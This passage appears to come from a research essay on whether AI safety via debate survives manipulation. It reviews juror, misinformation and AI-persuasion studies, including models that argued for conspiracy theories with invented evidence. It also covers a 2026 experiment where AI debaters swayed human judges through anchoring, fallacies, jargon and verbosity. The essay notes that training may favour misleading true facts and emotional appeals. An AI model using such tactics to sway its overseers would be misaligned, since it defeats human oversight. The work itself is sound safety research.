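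They then tried four remedies. The first was a plain instruction to ignore the evidence. In the second, they acknowledged that this is difficult and asked people to make the effort. In the third, they explained why a fair trial required it. The fourth was a cash bonus for giving the same verdict as most people who had never heard the forbidden evidence. The remedies reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

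*Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) also used an old conviction, this time in a murder trial after a bar fight. In its second experiment, with 624 participants, 43.5% convicted when they did not hear of the old conviction, 44.7% when they heard of it without objection, and 46.5% when the judge told them to disregard it. None of these differences is significant. Sandberg and colleagues take the result as further evidence that instructions fail, but they grant that the old conviction may have had no effect. The second point seems to me to undercut the first, because if the old conviction had no effect, the instruction had nothing to correct.

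They also tested a package of four additions to the instruction. Jurors promised in advance to disregard forbidden evidence and advised future jurors on how to do so. The judge explained why old convictions are less relevant, and the defence lawyer argued that the prosecution had raised this one because its case was weak. With the package, 37.2% convicted. The difference from the plain instruction only just reached significance on a one-tailed test (*p* = 0.049), and an overall comparison of the four groups found no significant difference (*p* = 0.37). The rate was also lower than among people who never heard about the conviction. Given the lawyer's argument, the package may have worked partly as ordinary advocacy for the defence.

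These results are reassuring about criminal records, but less so about debate training. Lawyers were wrong about what sways a jury in this case, and an average over everything they consider prejudicial would include many items that have no effect. Debate training, however, selects for messages that influence the judge as the wiretap did.

### Professional judges

Experience may help trial judges disregard evidence, since they know why the rules exclude it and regularly have to set aside things they have seen. Wistrich and colleagues tested 265 sitting American judges at five conferences, giving each judge some of seven invented cases. Some judges in each group, chosen at random, also learned something inadmissible. In most of the cases, these judges ruled on its admissibility themselves, and the table then includes only those of them who excluded it.

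| What some judges learned | Decision | Judges who did not learn it | Judges who had to disregard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff had asked for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average damages for a lost arm | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| The plaintiff had asked for $10 million in settlement talks | Average damages for a lost arm | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| The plaintiff had told his lawyer that he never asked for the film credit in dispute | Ruled for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
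| The complainant's sexual history | Convicted of sexual assault | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| The plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages for a crippled arm | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Average sentence for drug possession | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| The search had turned up drugs and a murder weapon | Found that police had grounds to search | 23.9% | 27.7% |
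| A confession made after police refused the suspect a lawyer | Convicted of robbery | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The difference for the old fraud convictions was only marginally significant, and the differences for the search and the confession were not significant. The other differences were significant.

The film credit case is the clearest failure. Judges who heard a tape and then excluded it as a legally protected conversation between lawyer and client decided the case much as if they had admitted it. Of the twelve judges who admitted it, 25% ruled for the plaintiff, against 29.2% of those who excluded it. The groups are small and were formed by the judges' own rulings, but excluding the tape seems to have made little difference. Longer experience on the bench didn't reliably protect judges in any of the cases. Some judges seem to have known their limits, including one who added a "recuse self"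 box to the questionnaire and ticked it.

The judges' success with the confession is harder to explain. The suspect had described throwing away his mask and gun outside the shop, a detail the police had not given him, so the judges had strong reason to think he was guilty. They still convicted at nearly the same rate as judges who knew of no confession. Wistrich and colleagues doubt that respect for constitutional rights explains this, since judges also take the confidentiality of legal advice seriously. They suggest that judges may take more care when an appeal court is likely to review the decision. In the search case, judges may have relied on a rule of thumb about police officers who say they smelled drugs, so the outcome of the search would have mattered little. With the confession, they may have silently demanded more proof to make up for what they knew.

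Nobody has tested these explanations against each other, and the successes may be less complete than they look. The search experiment had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of ten percentage points. We can rule out with some confidence an effect as large as the one in the film credit case, but not a smaller one that would still matter in a close debate.

### Photographs that make jurors angry

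Most of this evidence is factual, but the worry about debate is partly about emotion. In *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion* (2006), Bright and Goodman-Delahunty gave mock jurors a murder case with or without gruesome descriptions, and with gruesome, neutral or no photographs. The descriptions affected neither the jurors' emotions nor their verdicts. The gruesome photographs made jurors angrier at the defendant, and this anger made the rest of the prosecution's evidence seem stronger to them.

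The conviction rate was 41.2% with gruesome photographs, 38.2% with neutral ones and 8.8% with none, so seeing any photograph mattered far more than whether it was gruesome. The null result for descriptions is mildly reassuring for AI debates, which usually consist of text, although nobody had optimised those descriptions to sway the jurors.

Salerno's work, which CONCEPT Professional Training summarises in *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone*, tests the effect of emotion more cleanly. Colour photographs of a murder victim increased convictions by increasing disgust, while black-and-white versions did not. Both versions contained the same information relevant to the verdict, so better evidence can't explain the extra convictions.

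The theory behind that work predicts that people in this state will also give less thought to evidence that conflicts with their emotion, such as the defence's case. If so, Alice's appeal could lead the judge to give Bob's reply less thought, an effect the simple model above leaves out.

Comparing photographs shows how strongly they influence jurors, but not how much of that influence an instruction to disregard them would remove. On that question, Wistrich and colleagues cite Kari Edwards and Tamara Bryan, who concluded in 1997 that information is particularly hard to ignore when it arouses emotion.

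### Why the material keeps its effect

One explanation is that jurors build a story of the case as they listen, and the forbidden item changes how they understand everything else. Removing the item later doesn't undo this change. Wistrich and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which students tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. Experimenters gave them false scores and later revealed that all the notes were fake. Students who had received high scores still expected to do well at a genuine version of the task. One of them had decided that she was good at it because she enjoyed Sylvia Plath's poetry, and she continued to believe this after the score was discredited. Research on corrected misinformation has found similar effects outside the courtroom.

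A second explanation is that trying not to think of something keeps it in mind, because people must keep checking whether they are thinking of it. In one experiment, students who tried not to think of a white bear thought of one more than once a minute. They also thought of it more often afterwards, when they no longer had to avoid it. The theory predicts that this rebound is worse when people are mentally busy, as a judge trying to follow a technical debate would be.

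Jurors may also disagree with the instruction. If they believe that a tape is genuine and shows who committed a murder, they may see no good reason to ignore it, and some people resent being told what to think. *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts* (Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan, 1981) reports a result that fits this explanation. In the study, 288 mock jurors watched a videotaped trial. Forbidden evidence changed verdicts when it pointed to innocence but not when it pointed to guilt, and the judge's instructions made no difference in either case. The jurors may have been willing to break a rule to spare a defendant but not to convict one. However, Steblay and colleagues' pooled results show effects in both directions, so this asymmetry is not general.

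If jurors mainly disagree with the instruction, a good rebuttal showing that the item is worthless should remove its effect, as happened with the inaudible tape. If the item has already changed the story, even a good rebuttal will leave some of its effect. An experiment by Jonathan Golding and Jerry Hauselt in 1994 suggests that both happen. Participants rated a teaching assistant 9.33 out of 10 for niceness, or 6.58 after hearing something bad about her. When the speaker added that it probably shouldn't have been mentioned, the rating was 6.71. When the speaker said it was really about somebody else, the rating was 8.09. The request for discretion reversed about 5% of the drop in the rating and the factual correction about 55%, even though the correction meant that the information had nothing to do with her.

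### How far the comparison with debate holds

Courts exclude some evidence because it misleads people, but they exclude privileged conversations and illegal wiretaps for other reasons, such as protecting private legal advice or discouraging police misconduct. Much excluded evidence is informative, so a juror who relies on an illegal wiretap breaks a rule but may well get closer to the truth. Alice's remark about cold pupils, by contrast, carries no information about the roof, so courtroom results probably overstate how much of its effect would remain after someone clearly explained that it is irrelevant.

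That doesn't explain everything. The judges who heard a $10 million demand had little reason to want it to guide them, and Wistrich and colleagues think it implausible that they chose to follow it. The remedies Engel and colleagues tried, including a bonus, did not cancel the wiretap's effect.

A court's instruction also differs from Bob's warning in that it comes from an official with no stake in the outcome. Bob wants to win and Alice will answer him, which should make judges trust his warning less. But a rival can question the other side's motives, which a court can't do without appearing partial. Sandberg and colleagues describe experiments from 1997 by Steven Fein and colleagues in which a defence lawyer asked why the prosecutor had brought up inadmissible testimony. Jurors who heard this gave verdicts similar to those of people who had never heard the testimony.

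This is probably the best courtroom evidence for the 2018 defence, since an opponent named the move and its effect largely disappeared. But Sandberg and colleagues found no reliable benefit from suspicion alone in their first experiment, with 322 participants, though the old conviction may again have had no effect to correct. A judge in AI debate would also have to allow for false accusations of manipulation.

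Wistrich and colleagues recommend dividing the work between judges rather than giving them better instructions. One judge would handle settlement talks and disputes over evidence, and another would decide the case without ever seeing the forbidden material. Similarly, the council could have one judge rule on whether Alice's remark about the pupils is fair and, if it isn't, remove it from the transcript before another judge decides about the roof. But the first judge would still have to read the remark, and if it sways that judge, it stays in the transcript.

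## Corrected falsehoods and beliefs that an AI argued people into

Jurors who ignore a judge's instruction may disagree with it, so courtroom experiments can't show how much influence people would escape if they wanted to. Factual errors are a better test, because nobody has a principled reason to keep using a claim that turned out to be false. People often do anyway, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.

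### The warehouse fire

The best-known demonstration comes from Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, and two of their earlier conference papers describe similar experiments in detail. Students read short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. The fire captain suspects a short circuit in a closet, and a police investigator reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Other messages mention oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. The investigator then issues a correction saying that the closet was empty. After ten minutes on an unrelated task, the students answer questions about the fire. Some questions ask for facts, and others require an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay.

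Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, tested whether a quick correction helps. Among 64 students, those who never read about the paint and gas made an average of 1.3 inferences that fitted a story of carelessly stored materials. Those who read the correction six or seven messages later averaged 3.5, and those who read it in the next message averaged 4.0. The difference between these two groups was not significant. More than 90% of the corrected students remembered the correction, and leaving out the few who didn't did not change the pattern. This is discouraging for debate, because Bob's main advantage over a newspaper's corrections column is that he can answer Alice at once.

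The 1992 experiment had no group that read the false report without a correction, so it can't show how much the correction achieved. Johnson and Seifert (1993) added one in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*. Students who never saw a correction made 4.32 inferences about the paint and gas on average, and those who learned that the closet was empty made 4.14, so the correction made almost no difference. A third group learned that the closet was empty and also that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and emptied steel drums. They made 2.60, not far above the 2.10 made by students who had read about the rags but never about the paint. In the third group, 75% remembered the correction, compared with 95% of those who learned only that the closet was empty.

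So remembering a correction matters less than having another explanation to replace the falsehood. Without the paint, the students had no cause for the explosions. In a companion experiment, the paint and gas were in a shop across the street, with no apparent link to the fire. Most students remembered them, but hardly any used them to explain the fire.

The same applies to the council's roof. Alice said that pupils sat in their coats because the last official hesitated. If Bob only denies this, the judge still has no other explanation for why the pupils were cold. If he can show that the boiler broke and the spare part took a month to arrive, the judge no longer needs Alice's explanation. But Bob has to know of a true alternative, and often there won't be one. A critic who can tell that a solution is wrong, without knowing the right one, can only deny it.

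The measure somewhat overstates the effect. When Johnson and Seifert asked directly what caused the fire, only 13% of the students in the companion experiment named the paint and gas, although about 65% had referred to them somewhere. A debate judge also answers one direct question at the end, but reaches that answer through many smaller inferences, and the false report influenced inferences of that kind in the experiment.

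### How much corrections achieve on average

Across many studies, the effect of misinformation that remains after correction looks small. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining correlation of 0.05, about a tenth of a standard deviation, which only just reached significance. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, suited the audience's worldview and came from the source of the misinformation. They worked less well after a delay, after the falsehood had been repeated several times, or when people had attributed it to a credible source. Debate avoids long delays, though the warehouse students gained nothing from a prompt correction. But Alice, the source of the misinformation in a debate, has no reason to correct it.

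*How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), an earlier meta-analysis, found that corrections had a moderate effect on belief (*r* = 0.35, which is a correlation, not the share removed by rebuttal). Rebuttals after the fact worked better (0.38) than warnings beforehand (0.16), and appeals to coherence worked best (0.55). Corrections were also much more effective against falsehoods that experimenters had made up (0.48) than against ones already in circulation (0.14). Bob should therefore find it easier to correct an invented claim about trusses than a belief the judge already held.

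Researchers have disagreed about whether corrections work on scientific misinformation. A 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracin concluded that attempts to debunk it were on average unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, traced this result to the way the meta-analysis combined two different measures. One is how far people's beliefs move after a correction. The other, which the meta-analysis counted as negative, is how far the corrected beliefs still differ from those of people who were never misled. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the five the dieter failed to lose, and concluding that the diet did nothing.

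Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, answer that they never said corrections have no effect. An average of zero on their combined measure means that misinformation was corrected as much as it persisted. On its own, the correction effect is 0.39 standard deviations. They also report signs of publication bias in both directions. Researchers who study corrections seem to leave failed ones unpublished, while those who study persistence seem to leave out cases where little misinformation persisted.

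Simmons reanalysed the same data and got effects of 0.48 for correction and 0.39 for persistence. If the two add up to the original effect of the misinformation, corrections removed about 55% of it. The model of debate requires this fraction, but the estimate is unreliable. Simmons warns against citing such averages at all because the studies differ so much, and only 28% of the experiments measured both effects.

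Some early experiments suggested that a correction could backfire, because people who read one that repeated a myth often misremembered the myth as true. If this were common, Bob would strengthen Alice's appeal by quoting it. Later studies have often failed to find this effect. *Vaccination against misinformation* cites a reported increase in reliance on a falsehood after correction, along with studies that contradict it. *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility* describes newer work in which corrections that restated the falsehood worked better than ones that didn't. The corrections in that newer work came after a delay, so the findings may not fully apply to an immediate reply. But the averages above are also hard to reconcile with frequent backfiring, and the evidence gives Bob little reason to withhold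 a rebuttal.

### Conclusions and feelings that outlast the fact

The students in the suicide-note experiment showed belief perseverance, which means they kept believing a conclusion after learning that the evidence for it was false. A debriefing like theirs should be an unusually strong correction, because it comes from the people who supplied the falsehood and explains how they did it.

One explanation is that people draw further conclusions from a falsehood before anyone corrects it, and later fail to find them all. A judge who has spent three turns reasoning from Alice's appeal could have the same trouble. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the students in the 1992 experiment who read an immediate correction had almost no time to draw conclusions first. Johnson and Seifert suggest that people return to the falsehood after the correction, when they need to explain something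 new.

A person may fully accept that an accusation was false and still dislike the accused, but the evidence on this is thinner and less consistent. In three experiments reported in *Did he or didn't he?*, participants read 27 statements about a man called John. Most were neutral, such as that he likes to sing in the car, but one was damaging, for instance that he had an affair with his best friend's wife. Some participants later read a retraction. The experiments gave mixed results on whether the retracted accusation still affected their impression of him.

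Alice's appeal is harder to correct than an accusation against John, because the pupils may really have been cold. If they were, Bob has no false claim to correct and can only explain that the cold is irrelevant. Most research on corrected misinformation doesn't test that kind of reply.

### An AI that argues for conspiracy theories

Most of these experiments use a few sentences that were not written to be as persuasive as possible. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to debate. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI instructed to argue either for or against the theory. In three of the studies, the AI was allowed to invent evidence.

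The first study used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference isn't significant, so the truth had no clear advantage on average, although very large changes in belief were more often toward the truth. People also rated the misleading AI as less adversarial and its arguments as stronger. In the second study, standard GPT-4o was about as persuasive.

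Everyone the AI had tried to convince then received a correction. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. A second AI, which had the full transcript and the first AI's instructions, then discussed the false claims with them and rebutted each one. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its level before the persuasion. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below. One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, rose to 99% after talking to the first AI, and ended at 10% after the correction.

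This is the best evidence for the 2018 defence from outside the courtroom. The persuasion was strong, personal and full of lies, yet an equally capable AI reversed it within minutes.

Some of the first AI's influence may have remained even though belief ended below its starting point. The correction was also a new argument against the theory, and in the other half of the first study such an argument alone lowered belief by 12.1 points. If the correction was equally strong, people who had never been misled would have ended about 12 points below their starting point, while the misled participants ended only 5.8 points below theirs. On that assumption, roughly 6 of the 13.6 points remained. The same calculation for the second study leaves nearly 10 of 11.9 points. The comparison is loose because the second AI's task was to rebut particular claims, not to make the best case against the theory.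 A group that received only the correction would have settled the question, but there was none. Costello and colleagues also don't report whether the beliefs returned later.

They also found that the misleading AI had increased people's trust in AI and their belief in conspiracy theories that hadn't come up in the conversation. They measured these effects only before the correction, which may have reversed them as well.

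The third study is closer to the case of the cold pupils. Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, about a third as much as before, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory instead. Only about 6% of its checkable claims for the theories were clearly false. It persuaded people mostly by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which researchers call paltering. Bob couldn't rebut this by listing false claims, since there are few of them. He would have to supply the missing context, which takes longer.

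In the fourth study, which used newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised participants' belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the theories and lowered belief in them. Corrections again reversed the effect. Participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The three models that raised private belief didn't significantly increase the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory. People may be more careful about what they publicly endorse than about what they privately believe. If so, a judge who has to sign and defend a verdict could be somewhat harder to manipulate than these belief ratings suggest.

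### Warnings and labels

A warning takes much less time than a conversation, and a rule requiring one would be easy to add to a debate. The weakest kind only identifies the author. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about public policies moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but whether it named an AI or a human made no significant difference to how persuasive the messages were. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI, and another in which the label hardly mattered because the messages were tailored to each reader's personality. Such labels would do little in a debate, since the judge already knows that both sides are AIs.

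A warning that particular content is fake resembles Bob's accusation more closely. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a video in which a fictional official appears to admit taking a bribe. Participants rated his guilt from −3 to 3. In the second of three experiments, the average rating was 2.14 among those who saw a deepfake of the confession without a warning, and 0.62 among those who first read that the video was a deepfake. It was −0.29 in a control group, who saw a version in which noise covered the incriminating words. The warning therefore removed about 63% of the video's effect.

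Disbelief in the warning doesn't fully explain the video's influence, because 54% of the people in the first experiment who agreed that the video was fake still used what the man said in it to conclude that he was guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that the set-up may have confused people, because the official was fictional and some may have treated the fake video as part of the story. The groups in the second experiment were also small, with 34 to 48 people each.

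*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 1,250 people in Britain. A fake witness blamed a politician for a hit-and-run accident, and a warning that the content was probably false again reduced the effect on judgements of guilt without eliminating it. The paper also mentions an earlier study of a misleading AI-written article, in which telling readers that AI systems make mistakes did nothing by itself but removed the article's effect when combined with a later correction. A judge who expects manipulation may therefore get more out of Bob's reply, even if the expectation alone is little protection.

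Clark and Lewandowsky also attached the deepfake warning to a genuine video of the confession. The average guilt rating was 1.29, compared with 2.18 without the warning, so a false warning removed about a third of the effect of real evidence. The drop in their third experiment, which used a different video, was smaller and not significant. Still, Alice could exploit this by accusing Bob of manipulation when he presents a genuine permit. A rule that makes judges respond more strongly to accusations lets Bob remove more of the manipulation, but it also lets Alice remove some of the effect of real evidence.

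### A long correction and a short reply

The table compares the effects of different replies in experiments by Johnson and Seifert, Clark and Lewandowsky, and Costello and colleagues. The figures are counts of inferences for the fire, guilt ratings for the confession, and changes in belief for the conspiracy theories.

| Falsehood and reply | Never misled | Misled, no reply | Misled, with reply | Share removed |
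|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse fire, bare denial | 2.10 | 4.32 | 4.14 | 8% |
| Warehouse fire, denial and another cause | 2.10 | 4.32 | 2.60 | 77% |
| Fake confession, general warning that deepfakes exist | −0.29 | 2.14 | 0.73 | 58% |
| Fake confession, warning about this video | −0.29 | 2.14 | 0.62 | 63% |
| Conspiracy theory, AI correction (first study) | 0 | +13.6 | −5.8 | about 140% |

In the earlier model, Bob had to remove 37% of the weaker manipulation or 68% of the stronger one. None of these experiments measured log-odds, so the comparison is rough. But a bare denial would remove too little in both cases, a warning would be enough for the weaker manipulation, and a denial with a good alternative explanation would be enough for either. The share that rebuttal removes evidently depends heavily on what Bob says and is not a fixed property of the judge. This is good news for debate,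 because a more capable Bob should be better at finding the alternative explanation.

The 140% figure is the least likely to carry over to debate. The people in that study had a whole conversation with the correcting AI and could raise whatever still bothered them. The researchers had already told them in writing that the first AI might have lied, and the first AI was no longer there to answer. Bob gets a short statement, and the judge knows he is making it to win. Alice can then reply that he is dodging the issue, and she may have the last word. Meanwhile, the judge has to follow an argument about trusses. A debate could give Bob more room, but Alice would normally get the same amount.

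The misleading AI in Costello and colleagues' experiments was instructed to change people's minds during one conversation, and it was not rewarded for making the change survive a correction. Alice, by contrast, is trained on a reward that depends on the verdict, which comes after Bob has replied. In the model's notation, training favours appeals with a large (1 − *r*)*m* rather than just a large *m*, so a modest appeal whose effect Bob can hardly reduce would beat a more persuasive lie that he can expose. An opponent can expose the kind of lies used in the conspiracy study, so a trained debater would have reason to move away from them towards true but misleading facts, or feelings that involve no factual claim. Research on corrections is also least helpful in those cases.

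## A 2026 experiment with 369 human judges and manipulative debaters

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested manipulation within a debate, which the courtroom and psychology experiments did not do. They had AI debaters argue about detective stories with known culprits, gave one debater a manipulative style, and asked 369 people which side was accusing the real culprit. On average, the manipulative style helped that debater slightly. But the opponent had no chance to point out the manipulation, so the experiment tests only part of the 2018 defence.

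### Four mysteries and 68 debates

The stories come from a website of five-minute mysteries and concern a missing quarterback, a diamond necklace, a briefcase and a school trophy. In each, one debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent character whom the website's readers suspected most. The necklace, for instance, disappears from a bed during a cocktail party. The culprit is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave dents in thick carpet. The innocent suspect is Colonel Barrow, who arrives in a baggy suit with large pockets.

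Each debate had six turns. The debaters first described the case without accusing anyone, each choosing facts that suited its side. Each then presented an argument and, finally, a rebuttal. They could interpret the facts of the story but not invent new ones. The judges never saw the story, so they knew only what the debaters told them about it. Judges earned $4.50, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict.

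Liu and colleagues generated one fair debate for each of four stories, then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. An anchoring debater kept treating one early point as the standard for judging everything else. A fallacy debater used one of seven kinds of faulty reasoning, such as presenting two explanations as the only possible ones. A jargon debater restated ordinary facts in legal or forensic language, and a verbose debater wrote more than it needed to. The researchers produced two versions of each manipulation for each side of each story. Including the fair debates, there were 68 debates, and each judge read one.

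Testing each manipulation on both sides separates its influence from the correctness of the side using it. If only the accusers of innocent people had used jargon, a drop in accuracy could mean that jargon persuades judges or that it confuses them. Testing it on both sides distinguishes the two, because confusion lowers accuracy whichever side uses jargon, while persuasion raises accuracy when the debater using jargon is right and lowers it when that debater is wrong.

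Judges were correct in about 51% of both the fair and the manipulated debates, so a developer who monitored only average accuracy would have missed the manipulation.

### The size of the shift

Each side was the manipulative one about equally often, so judges immune to manipulation would have chosen the manipulative side about half the time. The actual judges chose it 58.6% of the time, which Liu and colleagues report as a shift of 8.6 percentage points in a preregistered test (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, *p* = .002).

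| Manipulation | Shift towards the side using it (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

None of the four effects is significant alone, since only about 75 judges saw each manipulation. All four estimates are in the same direction, but they are too imprecise to show whether one manipulation works better than another.

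Verbosity has the largest estimate but is the least clear case of manipulation. The verbose debater added a second reason and facts to support it, so some judges may have been responding to the extra evidence. People do seem to prefer longer answers, although those answers may also be better. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, humans preferred the longer of two responses in 60.2% of comparisons and AI judges in 64.9%. A word limit, such as the one Carro and colleagues gave their debaters, would probably remove much of this advantage. The other three manipulations average 7.8 points, and a rough calculation from the published coefficients suggests that together they would still be significant.

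In the simple model used earlier, manipulation of this strength multiplies the odds in favour of its side by about 1.44, compared with about 12 for the wiretap in the mock murder trial. A judge whose evidence favours the truth 4 to 1 would still be about 74% confident of the truth after the manipulation, and only a judge who started below 59% would change sides. Many judges were probably in that range, because even the fair debates barely helped them find the culprit. The effect could be smaller where debaters have stronger evidence.

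The statistical analysis also treats each judge as an independent observation. The interval accounts for variation among judges but not among stories, and the experiment used only four stories.

### The advantage of speaking first

Judges chose the manipulative side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% of the time when it spoke second (*p* = .004). Liu and colleagues attribute most of this difference to a general advantage to speaking first. In the fair debates, 71% of judges chose the first speaker.

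Compared with the fair debates, manipulation did not visibly help the first speaker, whose share went from 71% to 67%. It helped the second speaker a lot, raising their share from 29% to 50%. Manipulation may work better for the debater who has the last word, but only 72 people judged the fair debates, and chance could easily have made the first speaker's share in them several points too high.

Judges were also right more often when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first: 63% of the time versus 41% overall, and 75% versus 32% in the fair debates. If speaking order caused this, it would be a bigger problem than the manipulation. By Kovařík and Carey's test, the worst-case error would then be at least half the gap in the fair debates, or about 21 percentage points.

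However, Liu and colleagues never swapped the order of the speakers within a story. The debater who accused the culprit always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and second in the briefcase and trophy stories. The quarterback and necklace stories may have been easier, so with only four stories this balance can't prevent confounding, although they say it does.

Some evidence suggests that order mattered anyway. On the website, 88% of readers' votes on the trophy thief were for guilty, compared with 82% for the culprit in the quarterback story, so the trophy mystery doesn't seem to have been harder. Yet among the judges who explained their verdicts, 51% were right about the trophy and 72% about the quarterback. The fair trophy debate also kept the important clues, since five of six AI models that read it chose correctly.

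Studies that do swap the order find a similar bias in AI judges. When the judges in *PRIMEAPE* saw each pair of responses in both orders, they chose the first response both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second both times in 4.2%. They kept the same verdict after a swap only 64.8% of the time. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports a related effect in group discussions between AI models, where a strong model influenced the final answer more if it spoke first than if it spoke last.

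This bias is easier to deal with than most because a developer can hold each debate in both orders, with different judges, and average the verdicts. Averaging doesn't work for jargon or anchoring, because a developer can't reverse them without first recognising them.

### Who noticed the manipulation

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked the judges whether they had noticed biased arguing, which side had done more of it, and what form it took. Some bias was noticed by 55% of judges who read a manipulated debate and 49% of those who read a fair one, which suggests that most of these reports had little to do with the manipulation. Only 30% of judges in manipulated debates correctly identified the more biased side, and 11% correctly identified the kind of manipulation.

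Judges who identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time (*p* = .014). This seems to support the 2018 defence. We would expect a figure of about 48% if the manipulation had no effect on those judges, so perhaps an opponent only needs to make every judge notice the manipulation.

But judges answered the question after giving their verdict, and the experiment did not randomly assign which judges noticed manipulation. People who have just rejected a side are likely to think worse of how it argued. Suppose that none of 100 judges can detect manipulation, that 60 vote for the manipulative side, and that all 100 then accuse one side of bias. If 60% of them accuse the side they voted against, 48 accuse the manipulative side, including 24 who voted for it and 24 who didn't. These 48 judges chose the manipulative side 50% of the time, while the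 other 52 chose it 69% of the time. This gap is larger than the one in the real experiment, even though none of these judges detected manipulation.

More careful people might be both better at spotting manipulation and harder to sway. In that case, telling a careless judge about the manipulation might not make that judge as hard to sway.

Other results suggest that knowing about a manipulation in general offers little protection. Judges who said they were familiar with the kind of manipulation used in their debate were just as likely to follow it as those who weren't. Experience judging or taking part in debates didn't reliably help either. More confident judges were slightly more likely to choose the manipulative side, and those who gave the highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time, so a developer couldn't solve the problem by keeping only the confident verdicts.

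In a written explanation, one judge said they voted against the colonel because the argument against him seemed more persuasive, and that his large pockets offered a better opportunity than the dents in the carpet. The colonel's accuser was the verbose debater in that version, but the judge experienced the verbosity as a better argument. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. However, most of those who relied on physical evidence had read the two stories on which judges did best, and they still chose the manipulative side 69% of the time.

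None of the four manipulations aimed at the judge's feelings, so the experiment provides little evidence about appeals like Alice's remark about cold pupils. Emotional appeals may be harder to recognise. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), people were worse at spotting fallacies after an AI rewrote the arguments in emotional language. Their accuracy fell by 5.5% in relative terms, and a combined score for naming the type of fallacy fell by 14.5%. The rewritten arguments were only slightly more convincing overall, but people found arguments more convincing when they noticed no fallacy. This is some reason to think Bob could help by pointing out the fallacy.

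### The opponent could not object

Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulative debater's turns and kept the opponent's turns exactly as they were in the fair debate. They also instructed the debaters to answer a fixed summary of the other side's position and ignore its wording. If an accuser made the case against the colonel sound like forensic science by calling the colonel's pockets a means of concealment with high probative value, an ordinary opponent could reply that this only means the pockets were big. The opponent in this experiment could dispute the case but not that language.

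The 8.6 points therefore measure the influence that remains when the other side rebuts the accusation but not the manipulation. They give no estimate of *r*, the share of a manipulation's effect that a reply naming it would remove. The other side had no opportunity to respond to the presentation, so Liu and colleagues go too far when they write that presentation can influence judges even when the other side has an opportunity to respond. The experiment is evidence against the hope that arguing well about the facts will by itself cancel a rhetorical trick.

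The 8.6-point figure probably overestimates the effect of jargon or verbosity in general, because Liu and colleagues selected manipulated debates that had swayed AI judges. Six models judged each manipulated debate before any person read it. The researchers kept the debate only if, compared with the fair version, at least one model switched to the manipulative side and none switched away. Otherwise they generated it again. In one jargon-filled debate about the trophy, the number of models that chose correctly fell from five to zero.

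The figure may be too low in one respect, though, because debate training would select far more heavily than this experiment, which required only one model in six to change its mind. Liu and colleagues also told their debaters which tricks to use, so the experiment can't show whether debaters would learn these tricks, or better ones, through training.

### Experiments that name the manipulation

Nobody seems to have tested the objection directly in an AI debate by randomly assigning both the manipulation and a reply that points it out. Carro and colleagues, who also studied human judges, told both debaters to combine logic with persuasive rhetoric, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of the rhetoric.

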